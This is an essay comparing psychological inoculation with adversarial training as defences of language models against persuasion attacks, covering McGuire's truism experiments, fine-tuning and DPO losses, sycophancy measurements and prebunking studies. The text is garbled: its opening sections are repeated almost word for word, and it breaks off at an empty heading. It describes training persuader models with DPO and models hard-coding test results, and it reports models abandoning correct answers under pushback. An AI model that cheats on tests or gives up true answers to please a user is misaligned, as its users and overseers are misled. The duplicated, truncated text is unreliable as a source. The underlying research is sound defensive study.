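# Does inoculating language models against persuasion differ from adversarial training?

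## What inoculation and adversarial training are

In social psychology, inoculation is a way of protecting a belief from persuasion. A person is given a weakened attack on the belief together with a refutation, and is usually warned that more attacks will come. The name comes from medicine, where a weakened virus prepares the body for the full-strength one. Adversarial training is a machine learning method in which engineers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train the model on those inputs until it gives the desired output.

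People can talk large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, out of correct answers. A persuasion attack is a message or dialogue that uses argument, appeal or pressure to try to move a model away from a correct answer or its intended behaviour. Inoculation and adversarial training both defend against such attacks through exposure in advance, so "inoculating" a language model may only be a new name for a technique engineers already had. If the two differ in a way that changes how a model behaves, sixty years of inoculation experiments on people may point to a better defence.

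### One belief and two ways to protect it

Inoculation research began with the American psychologist William McGuire, who studied truisms, or beliefs that hardly anybody disputes. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, used four health beliefs that college students accepted as truisms. One was "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible." Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, where 15 meant full agreement.

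McGuire's refutational defence was a passage of about 600 words. It called the belief obviously true, mentioned occasional misguided attacks on it, and named two arguments used in them. The rest refuted both arguments in detail, with facts or apparent facts. The later attack had the same length and layout, but it opened by claiming that modern research was casting doubt on the belief, and it supported the arguments. Another of the four beliefs was that people should see a doctor every year, and McGuire's arguments against it included that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and encourage hypochondria.

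An attack on toothbrushing in the same style (an illustration, not McGuire's wording) might be that people who brush after every meal wear their teeth down, because acids in food soften the enamel and brushing straight after eating scrubs some of it away. A refutation is a written explanation of what is wrong with a particular argument. A refutation of this one could be that saliva soon hardens the enamel again, so the argument is a reason to avoid brushing in the first minutes after eating, but not to stop brushing after meals.

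To inoculate a student, a psychologist would mention the enamel argument in a sentence and then refute it at length. The student would notice that a belief he had never thought of defending has opponents. Inoculation theorists call this recognition "threat", and they hold that it motivates the student to defend the belief. A forewarning tells the student that an attack may follow but doesn't refute its content.

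An engineer who wanted a language model to hold the same belief would probably use a different method. She might have a second model write hundreds of attacks on toothbrushing, select the ones that succeeded against the first model, and train it to answer those same attacks with the right conclusion. Because the retrained model may have new weaknesses, she would repeat the process until she found few successful attacks.

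In this version the engineer wants the strongest attacks she can find, while the psychologist wants a weak one. She can train the model to answer "Yes, brush after every meal", which is correct without the point about saliva, and she gives it no warning. But the definition of adversarial training also allows a refutation as the desired output and a forewarning in the prompt, and an engineer who added both would have something close to inoculation. Because the two methods can overlap in this way, attack strength, the output the model is trained to give and the warning each need a separate test.

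### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training starts from a measure of error. Take a prompt *x*, say the enamel attack, and a reply *y* that the engineer wants. The next-token loss adds up how improbable each token of that reply was under the model's current weights θ:

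$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token *t*. If the model gives the first token of the wanted reply a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss; at 0.5, it adds about 0.7. The gradient of the loss contains a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The software moves every weight a small step against its slope, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the step size, and then goes on to the next batch of examples.

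Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to a model that has already learned to write, using prompts paired with chosen replies. The chosen reply is the training target, the output that training makes more likely for that prompt. The loss is computed only on the words of the reply, so it falls whether the model learns to check the argument about enamel in some way or learns to answer "no" to any message that opens with "modern research". Finding out which it learned requires further experiments on the trained model.

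Preference optimisation trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, a better one *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻. A widely used form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, with this loss for each pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one, measured against the frozen copy. In the toothbrushing case, the better reply might explain the role of saliva and the worse one might concede.

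Attackers can also use DPO to make models more persuasive. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, pairing messages that had convinced a listener model of a false claim with messages that had failed. Training on 3,000 examples was enough to make the models more persuasive with most of the strategies tested.

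All of this changes the model's weights, and the change stays for every later conversation. If an engineer instead pastes the refutation about saliva above the user's message, the model's answer may well improve, but its weights don't change, and the effect disappears when the text is removed. McGuire's students had five minutes with each passage and could not turn back to it, so whatever protection they had during the attack was in their heads. A model with the refutation in its prompt is more like a student who can still read the passage during the attack. Some experiments on "inoculated" models change the weights and others only add text to the prompt, and a good result with one method is no evidence that the other works.

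Inoculation prompting keeps a model from picking up a bad habit during fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning a model on programs that cheat by hard-coding the expected test results teaches it to cheat. The remedy in *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing two papers on the technique, is to add to the training prompts an explicit request for code that works only on the given test. The prompt already makes cheating likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to cheat by default, and it cheats less once the request is removed. In another experiment, the training examples solved maths problems correctly but always confirmed what the user believed, and the aim was for the model to learn the maths without the flattery. The technique is still not a defence against persuasion, because it involves no attack on a belief and no refutation of such an attack.

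### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion without settling whether language models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. They ask a model a question, argue against its answer for one or more turns, and ask again. They count the model as persuaded if it now gives the answer they argued for. Ju and colleagues define a persuader's success as the share of facts on which the listener ends up with the false answer, and the listener's resistance as one minus that share.

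Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, use a careful version of this protocol with yes/no questions. After each persuasive message, they ask the question again in a separate prompt that allows only "yes" or "no", and read the answer from the model's first-token probabilities. They keep this check out of the conversation so that it cannot influence the next turn. The check is useful because a model's written reply can still oppose an argument after its yes/no answer has shifted.

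Models are usually scored by counting changed answers, which is cruder than the 15-point scale of agreement McGuire used. When his students faced an attack with no defence, their average agreement fell from 12.44 to 9.94. A student with those scores would count as unpersuaded under the usual scoring for models, because 9.94 is still on the agreeing side of the scale.

The count can also mislead because models sometimes change an answer when nobody has argued with them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, correct for this by replaying every conversation with only the pushback removed and counting the difference between the two rates of change. (Sycophancy means a model's tendency to side with its user.) The correction can be large. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of change without pushback reached 26% on the deeper arithmetic problems.

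Some changes of answer are improvements. Misleading persuasion pushes a model towards a wrong answer or a harmful act, and corrective persuasion pushes it towards the right answer when it has the wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the two outcomes separately for a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. Under pushback, the models abandoned right answers for wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When they started out wrong, the same pushback brought them to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since a model that got a question wrong may not know the answer. But a defence that froze every answer would prevent both kinds of change, and it would still get a perfect score if only abandoned right answers were counted.

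Current models hold on to simple facts well. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight recent models with extended reasoning switched off, pushed a fixed answer or opinion for three turns, and scored the last reply. The models adopted the pushed answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts. Toothbrushing probably belongs in this category. On logic puzzles, the figure was 6.4% when a single clue refuted the pushed answer and 29.7% when refuting it took at least four clues together. On personal choices, which have no right answer, the models endorsed the pushed choice 77.0% of the time.

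Many of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models that could not solve them. Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles beyond their ability and in 3.5% of those about puzzles they could reliably solve. Two of the models conceded on no puzzles when rerun with maximum reasoning. A model can seem easy to persuade because it is unable to check the claim, and I don't expect practice at resisting persuasion to give it that ability.

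## What inoculation and adversarial training are

Inoculation, in social psychology, is a way of protecting a belief from persuasion. A person encounters a weakened argument against the belief along with a refutation, and usually a warning that more such arguments will come. The name comes from medicine, where a weakened virus prepares the body for the full-strength one. In adversarial training, a machine learning method, engineers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train the model on those inputs until it gives the desired output.

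People can talk large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, out of correct answers. A persuasion attack is a message or dialogue that uses argument, appeal or pressure to try to move a model away from a correct answer or its intended behaviour. Inoculation and adversarial training both prepare for such attacks through exposure beforehand, so they may be the same procedure. If they are, "inoculating" a language model is only a new name for a technique engineers already had. If they differ in a way that changes how a model behaves, sixty years of experiments on people may help engineers build a better defence.

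### One belief and two ways to protect it

Inoculation research began with the American psychologist William McGuire, who studied beliefs that hardly anybody disputes. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) used four health beliefs that college students accepted as truisms, including "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible." Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, with 15 for full agreement.

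McGuire's refutational defence was a passage of about 600 words. It described the belief as obviously true, mentioned occasional misguided attacks on it, and named two arguments used in them. The rest of the passage refuted both arguments in detail, with real or apparent facts. The later attack had the same length and layout, but it opened by claiming that modern research was casting doubt on the belief, and it supported the arguments instead of refuting them. Another of the four beliefs was in yearly visits to the doctor, and McGuire's arguments against it included the claims that check-ups would overwhelm medical facilities and encourage hypochondria.

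An attack on toothbrushing in the same style might be that acids in food soften tooth enamel and brushing straight after a meal scrubs some of it away, so people who brush after every meal wear their teeth down (the wording is an illustration, not McGuire's). A refutation is text that explains what is wrong with a particular argument. Here it could be that saliva soon hardens the enamel again, so the argument counts only against brushing in the first minutes after eating, not against brushing after meals in general.

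To inoculate a student, a psychologist would mention the enamel argument in a sentence and then refute it at length. The student would notice that a belief he had never thought of defending has opponents. Inoculation theorists call this recognition "threat" and hold that it motivates him to defend the belief. Telling the student that an attack may follow, without refuting its content, is called forewarning.

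An engineer who wanted a language model to hold the same belief might instead have a second model write hundreds of attacks on toothbrushing, keep the ones that made the first model give in, and train the first model to answer those specific attacks with the right conclusion. Since the retrained model may have new weak spots, she would repeat the process until the search found few attacks that worked.

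In this version, the engineer wants the strongest attacks she can find, while the psychologist wants a weak one. The engineer doesn't need the point about saliva, because "Yes, brush after every meal" is a correct output and training on it is enough. She also gives the model no warning. But the definition of adversarial training allows a refutation as the desired output and a forewarning in the prompt, and an engineer who added both would have something close to inoculation. Comparing the names therefore does little to show whether the methods differ, so researchers need to test attack strength, the rewarded output and the warning separately.

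### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training starts from a measure of error. Take a prompt *x*, say the enamel attack, and a reply *y* that the engineer wants. The next-token loss adds up how improbable each token of that reply was under the model's current weights θ:

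$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token *t*. If the model gives the first token of the wanted reply a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss, compared with about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, contains a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The software moves every weight a small step against its slope, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. It then repeats this with the next batch of examples.

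Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to a model that has already learned to write, using prompts paired with chosen replies. The chosen reply is the training target, the output that training makes more likely for a given input. The loss covers only the words of the reply, so it falls whether the model learns to check the argument about enamel in some way or learns to answer "no" to any message that opens with "modern research". Only further experiments on the trained model can show which it learned.

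Preference optimisation trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, a better one *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻. A widely used form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, with this loss for each pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. In the toothbrushing case, the better reply might explain the role of saliva and the worse one might concede.

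Attackers can also use DPO. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train persuaders, pairing messages that had convinced a listener model of a false fact with messages that had failed. 3,000 training examples were enough to make three open models with seven to eight billion weights each more persuasive with most of the strategies tested.

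All of this changes the model's weights, and the change stays for every later conversation. An engineer can instead paste the refutation about saliva above the user's message. The model's answer may well improve, but its weights stay the same and the effect disappears when the text is removed. McGuire's students had five minutes with each passage and could not turn back to it, so any protection they had during the attack came from what they had retained. A model with the refutation in its prompt is more like a student who keeps the passage open on the desk. A good result with prompt text is therefore no evidence that training on the same text would work, or vice versa.

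Inoculation prompting keeps a model from picking up a bad habit during fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning a model on programs that hard-code a test's expected results teaches it to cheat. The remedy in *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing two papers on the technique, is to add to the training prompts an explicit request for code that works only on the given test. The prompt already makes cheating likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to cheat by default, and it cheats less once the request is gone. One experiment did involve flattery. Its training examples solved maths problems correctly but always confirmed what the user believed, and the aim was for the model to learn only the maths. Despite its name, though, the technique is not a defence against persuasion, because it involves neither an attack on a belief nor a refutation of that attack.

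### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion by asking a model a question, arguing against its answer for one or more turns, and asking again. They count the model as persuaded if it now gives the answer they argued for. This measure does not depend on whether language models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Ju and colleagues define a persuader's success as the share of facts on which the listener ends up with the false answer, and the listener's resistance as one minus that share.

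In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) use a careful version of this protocol with yes/no questions. After each persuasive message, they ask the question again in a separate prompt that permits only "yes" or "no", and take the answer from the model's probabilities for the first token. They keep this check out of the conversation so that it cannot influence the next turn. The check is useful because a model's reply can reject an argument even when its answer has shifted.

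McGuire recorded how strongly his students agreed on a 15-point scale, which is more precise than counting changed answers. Their average agreement was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 when they faced an attack without a defence. Because 9.94 is still on the agreeing side of the scale, a student with that score would count as unpersuaded under the usual scoring for models.

The count can also mislead because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback. To correct for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay every conversation with only the line of pushback deleted and count only the difference in how often the answer changes. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user.) The correction can be large, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without pushback up to 26% of the time on the deeper arithmetic problems.

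Persuasion can be misleading, pushing a model towards a wrong answer or a harmful act, or corrective, pushing it towards the right answer when it has the wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how often pushback had each effect on the answers of a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The models abandoned right answers for wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since a model that got a question wrong may not know the answer. But a defence that stopped a model from ever changing its answer would also prevent these corrections, and it would still get a perfect score on a measure that counted only abandoned right answers.

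Current models rarely give up simple facts under pressure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off, pushed a fixed answer or opinion for three turns, and scored the last reply. The models adopted the pushed answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts. Claims about toothbrushing probably belong in this category. On logic puzzles, the models adopted the pushed answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it and 29.7% of the time when refuting it took at least four clues together. They endorsed personal choices, which have no right answer, 77.0% of the time.

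Much of the yielding on hard puzzles came from models that could not solve them. Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles beyond their ability and in 3.5% of those about puzzles they could reliably solve. Two of the models, when rerun with maximum reasoning, did not concede on any puzzle. A model that seems easily persuaded may be unable to check the claim, and practice at resisting would not obviously give it that ability.

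The wording of the push made little difference in Yang and colleagues' study. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, and repetition with an added fallacy or emotional appeal succeeded in slightly fewer. Huang and Zhang found that the models most easily moved by a user who states the opposite opinion are mostly not the ones moved by a user who only disputes the answer. The two findings are compatible because every push in Yang and colleagues' study named the answer the user wanted.

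Neither study tried developed arguments of the kind McGuire wrote. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, came closer. The researchers had nine leading models judge, for example, whether a text was toxic or machine-written, and then pressed them to reverse the verdict. Scripted pushback changed 25–71% of verdicts, while a second AI that adapted each challenge to the conversation changed 62–91%. The scripted challenges, which were milder, gained almost nothing after the second turn, but the second AI kept gaining through all ten. The test used items on which a judge was likely to be uncertain, so ordinary verdicts would probably hold up better.

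None of the studies behind these figures for current models trained a defence. Most studies that train one use small, older open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama models, along with the closed GPT-4o-mini, on cases where persuasion had succeeded. Before this training, their smallest Llama, with three billion weights, went from a right answer to a wrong one on about 96% of the questions. The questions and attacks differed from those behind the 1.3% for current models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But a method that helps a model so easily persuaded may have little room to improve a current one, at least where the facts are easy to check.

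## How inoculation works in people

McGuire chose truisms because he expected them to be easy to overturn. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against their beliefs, so someone who has never heard a belief disputed is sure of it but has no practice defending it. He compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to infection.

### The steps of an experiment

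After extensive pretesting, McGuire chose health advice. At least three-quarters of the students he surveyed marked the top of the 15-point scale for beliefs such as the need to brush after every meal.

The weakened attack in his defences made the same claim as the later full attack, but it gave the claim less support and was followed by a refutation.

McGuire wrote two refutational passages for each belief, each answering a different pair of arguments, and two attacks, each using one of those pairs. In what researchers call a refutational-same design, a student who had read why the enamel argument fails would face that argument again. In a refutational-different design, the student would face a new argument, perhaps that frequent brushing damages the gums.

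To hide the purpose of his experiments, McGuire told students he was developing a test of analytic thinking for choosing government officials, and he asked them to underline the crucial clause in each paragraph. The attack came minutes, two days or a week after the defence, depending on the experiment. The students then rated their own beliefs, supposedly so that he could check whether their opinions had affected their reading. He compared the average ratings of groups that had received a defence and an attack, only one of them, or neither, and took no ratings before the defence.

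### Refuting attacks or supporting the belief

The most obvious way to protect a belief is to give people more reasons for it. In the first inoculation experiment, published in 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared this supportive defence with a refutational one. The attack came two days later and used the arguments that the refutations had answered. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, gives the average beliefs:

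| Defence | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 6.64 |
| Supportive | about 14.3 | 7.39 |
| Refutational | about 13.9 | about 10.3 |

The attack lowered undefended beliefs by about six points. Refutations prevented about 60% of that loss. Supporting reasons prevented about an eighth, which was not significantly different from no defence, even though they had raised belief the most before the attack. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. A person's stated confidence after a defence is therefore a poor guide to how well the defence will hold.

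*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands and found a smaller effect. It used one of McGuire's beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a new one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence and lowered belief by 1.40 points in the refutational group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 2.22 in the group with no defence. The inoculated students finished at 11.51 and the undefended ones at 10.91, a gap of 0.6 points, compared with more than three in McGuire and Papageorgis's experiment. On antibiotics alone, inoculated students did not resist significantly better than undefended ones.

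Fransen and colleagues also weakened the comparison by dropping students who rated either belief below 10 after the defence. The defences had already shifted these ratings, so the rule may have removed slightly different kinds of students from each group.

Beliefs can also stop being truisms over time. By 1978, Vinson found that only a quarter of the ratings for toothbrushing were at the top of the scale. In a pilot test by Fransen and colleagues, none of McGuire's original beliefs reached an average of 13. Refutation may lose its advantage once people know that a belief has critics. Vinson describes an experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive and refutational passages both gave strongly held beliefs complete protection. Pryor attributed this to the students already knowing arguments on both sides, so that they needed no refutation to alert them.

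Even in the 1960s, students may have known more arguments against truisms than McGuire supposed. In a pilot study for *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968), students had five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. They wrote about as many against truisms, including McGuire's four, as against statements that drew less agreement.

### Arguments that nobody had refuted

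In 1961, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some arguments against a belief also protects it from others, which matters because nobody can list every future attack. The attack came a week after the defence. Average belief was 13.23 without an attack and 5.73 after an attack with no defence. Students who had read refutations of other arguments averaged 8.70 after the attack, well above the undefended group and not significantly different from students who had read refutations of the arguments used in the attack.

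McGuire got a different result in the toothbrushing experiment, where the attack came immediately after the defence. Students given refutations had an average belief score of 12.16 when the attack repeated the refuted arguments. When the attack used new arguments, their average was 9.96, practically the same as the 9.94 of students with no defence.

McGuire proposed that a refutation protects a belief in two ways. It discredits the arguments it answers, which works immediately. It also alarms people into looking for further support for their belief, which takes time because they have never had to defend it. He had some indirect evidence for this. When students read a supportive passage as well as a refutation, belief after an immediate attack with new arguments was about 11.3. The supportive passage apparently gave them material they would otherwise have had to find themselves.

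A later experiment that Vinson summarises fits this account. Protection against new arguments was stronger after two days than at first. Protection against the refuted arguments barely changed over two days but had dropped significantly after a week. The small benefit of supportive passages disappeared within two days.

McGuire also asked whether people do better with refutations they write themselves. In the experiment with Papageorgis, some students read a finished refutation, while others saw the argument against the belief and had to write their own refutation. The readers averaged about 11.3 after the attack and the writers about 9.3. The writing was poor, and according to Foster, about half the students without an outline produced at most one defensive argument.

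In another 1961 experiment, reading worked better when the next attack used the refuted arguments, and writing worked better when it used new ones. McGuire thought that a student who failed to answer an argument would be bothered by it and later look for material, some of which would help against other attacks. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess because he did not observe students doing this.

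### Threat and counterarguing

Inoculation theorists usually attribute the protection to threat and counterarguing. Threat motivates people to defend a belief, and they defend it by counterarguing, or producing arguments against an attack. A refutation gives them arguments to use and an example of how to counterargue.

Some of the early evidence for threat came from forewarnings. In 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis told some students beforehand that an attack was coming. The forewarned students averaged 11.67 after the attack, and the others averaged 10.93. The whole gain came from students who had read supportive passages, and the warning added nothing measurable for those who had read refutations. McGuire had predicted this because a refutation, unlike a supportive passage, already shows a student that his belief has opponents.

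The direct evidence for counterarguing was weaker. Papageorgis and McGuire had students write down arguments against the attack they had just read. Inoculated students wrote slightly more, but a difference of that size could occur by chance nearly one time in five. High school teachers rated the quality of the arguments out of five, giving inoculated students an average of 3.19 and undefended students 3.01. Vinson points out that the teachers had no training in judging arguments.

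The result was clearer when students rated the credibility of the attack's arguments. Students who had received no defense rated them at 53.69 out of 70, while those who had read refutations of those arguments rated them at 45.20. Students who had read refutations of other arguments gave ratings similar to the second group's.

The protection may have transferred to new arguments because students learned that arguments against toothbrushing tend to be bad, and then discounted the next one without working out what was wrong with it. McGuire expected refutations to make any further attack on the same belief less impressive. He counted any resistance to an attack as a success, so his experiments did not penalize this shortcut. But one of his truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer advise. A student thoroughly inoculated on that subject would have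 resisted good advice against yearly X-rays.

### What the pooled studies found

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 inoculation studies with more than 10,000 participants in a 2010 meta-analysis. Fransen and colleagues give its main effect sizes as *f* = 0.21 for inoculation compared with no treatment (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.24) and *f* = 0.11 for inoculation compared with supportive messages (0.06 to 0.16). For two groups of equal size, *f* is half the difference between their averages in standard deviations, so inoculated people scored on average about 0.4 standard deviations higher than untreated people and 0.2 higher than those who had read supportive messages.

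Both effects are modest. The smaller one matters more for the theory because it tests McGuire's claim that refuting attacks on a belief protects it better than adding reasons for it. An advantage over no treatment is weaker evidence, since anything that makes people think about a belief might produce one. Only about half the studies compared refuting attacks with adding reasons. The meta-analysis omits McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics.

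Banas and Rains also tested what made inoculation stronger or weaker, and *Inoculation Theory* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results. Protection extended to arguments that the treatment had not mentioned. But greater threat was not linked to greater resistance, and a moderate delay was no better than a short or long one. Moderate involvement with the issue did not help either, although theorists had predicted it would. Protection began to fade after about 13 days.

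The failure to find the expected effect of threat is awkward for the theory, because threat is supposed to start the process, but it doesn't refute the theory. The pooled studies differed in topic, audience and message, and problems in how researchers handled threat could have hidden a real effect. The result on delay is harder to reconcile with McGuire's account, in which people need time to gather material before they can resist a new argument. Researchers have better evidence that inoculation works, and that it carries over to new arguments, than they have about why it works.

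The effect extends well beyond truisms. In a 2013 experiment that Kitsch and colleagues describe, Banas and Gregory Miller found that a single page of inoculating text made a 40-minute clip from a film about 9/11 conspiracy theories less persuasive. The inoculation helped less when people first read a message that explained how inoculation works and asked them to consider both sides and think for themselves.

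### From single claims to manipulation techniques

Refuting the enamel argument protects, at most, beliefs about toothbrushing. People who want to counter misinformation on social media have to deal with thousands of false claims, including many that nobody has made yet. Since the late 2010s, many of these people have therefore turned to "prebunking" manipulation techniques. They show people a harmless example of a trick, such as fearmongering or a false choice, and explain how it works, hoping that people will then recognise it on any subject.

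Some of the earliest versions were games. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden made one in which players had to invent fake news, which revived McGuire's idea of having people take an active part. According to Kitsch and colleagues, playing it made fake articles seem less reliable and persuasive.

Short videos reach more people. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran them as YouTube ads and quizzed viewers within a day. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers recognised the misinformation technique about 5–10% more often than people who had not seen a video.

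Van der Linden and colleagues then tried a 19-second video on Instagram, aimed at British users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, and its weakened example was an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. Users later saw a one-question poll about a different made-up headline. Among 403 respondents in each group, 59.6% of those who had seen the video identified the manipulation, compared with 38.2% of those who hadn't. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

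Those are large differences for 19 seconds of video, but the study has serious limits. Only about 1% of the users who saw the poll answered it. People counted as treated only if they watched at least half the video, and Instagram's advertising system did not allow full randomisation. The people who answered after five months were probably different from those who answered at first, and far fewer of them came from the treated group.

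The protection also lasted unusually long, whereas in the older studies it faded quickly. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026), in *Inoculation Against Misinformation*, argue that threat and motivation matter but that memory is essential for lasting protection, so they recommend booster messages. A single technique is easier to remember than several, which may have helped the protection last on Instagram.

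Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique-based prebunking is inoculation in McGuire's sense. McGuire's treatments always concerned the belief under attack and were meant to make people build a case for it. A video about fearmongering doesn't give viewers reasons to hold a particular belief, such as one about yoga. It may help them notice that a headline is manipulative, but they can notice this and still be influenced by the claim.

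### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a reader flags 60% of misleading headlines and 20% of honest ones as misleading. After a prebunking video, she flags 75% of the misleading headlines. If she still flags 20% of the honest ones, she has become better at telling the two apart, but if she now flags 35% of the honest ones, she has mostly become more suspicious. A study that showed her only misleading headlines would record the same improvement in both cases.

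Psychologists separate the two changes with signal detection theory. Call the share of misleading items flagged *H* (hits) and the share of honest items flagged *F* (false alarms). Discrimination, *d′*, and response bias, *c*, are then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reader's *d′* starts at 1.10 and rises to 1.52 in the first case. In the second case it barely changes, to 1.06, but *c* falls from 0.29 to −0.14, which means she has become more willing to flag any item.

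In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection methods to reanalyse five studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Where the true and false news items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested inoculation against emotional manipulation using headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether each headline was manipulative. The treatment helped people spot the manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

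In reply, van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, which found that inoculation helps people recognise manipulation without making them overly sceptical of credible content. They also read Pennycook's result more hopefully, as evidence that inoculation and accuracy prompts work well together.

Simchon's result concerns recognising manipulation and Pennycook's concerns recognising falsehood, and separating these skills resolves much of the disagreement. Both results can be right, because a headline can be calm but false, or alarming but true. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that content can be emotionally charged without being fallacious, but maintain that the same facts could be presented without the manipulation.

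The criticism of the games is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any study without honest items. The Instagram poll used one manipulative headline and no honest one, so its 21-point gain could reflect better judgement, more suspicion or both.

### Findings that could be tested on a language model

Researchers could check each of these human results on a model:

- Refutations protect a belief better than extra reasons for it, even when the extra reasons produce more confidence before the attack.
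- Refuting some arguments against a belief gives protection against others.
- Ready-made refutations work best against the arguments they answer, while self-written ones work best against new arguments.
- A forewarning helps those who have only supporting reasons and adds little to a refutation.
- Protection fades, and boosters can prolong it.
- Learning about manipulation techniques improves recognition of manipulation more than it improves recognition of falsehood.
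- Refutation loses its advantage over support when the belief is already known to be disputed, which may be true of almost every belief for a model trained on the internet.

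## How adversarial training works in language models

Engineers first used adversarial training on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the mathematical form that later work on language models builds on. In notation suited to text, the objective is:

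$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L(\theta,\,x\oplus a,\,y)\Big]$$

As before, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the reply the engineer wants, and *L* is the next-token loss. *D* is the source of the prompts and replies, *A* is the set of attacks she wants to defend against, and *x* ⊕ *a* is the prompt after attack *a* alters it. "Max" means taking the attack in *A* that makes the loss highest, 𝔼 means averaging that loss over prompts, and "min" means choosing the weights θ that make the average as low as possible.

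If the loss is low under the worst attack in *A*, it is low under every attack in *A*. Mądry and colleagues present this as a security guarantee, but it doesn't cover attacks outside *A*. It also depends on the search finding the worst attack, which nobody can be sure of when *A* contains every persuasive message someone might write.

### One round of training

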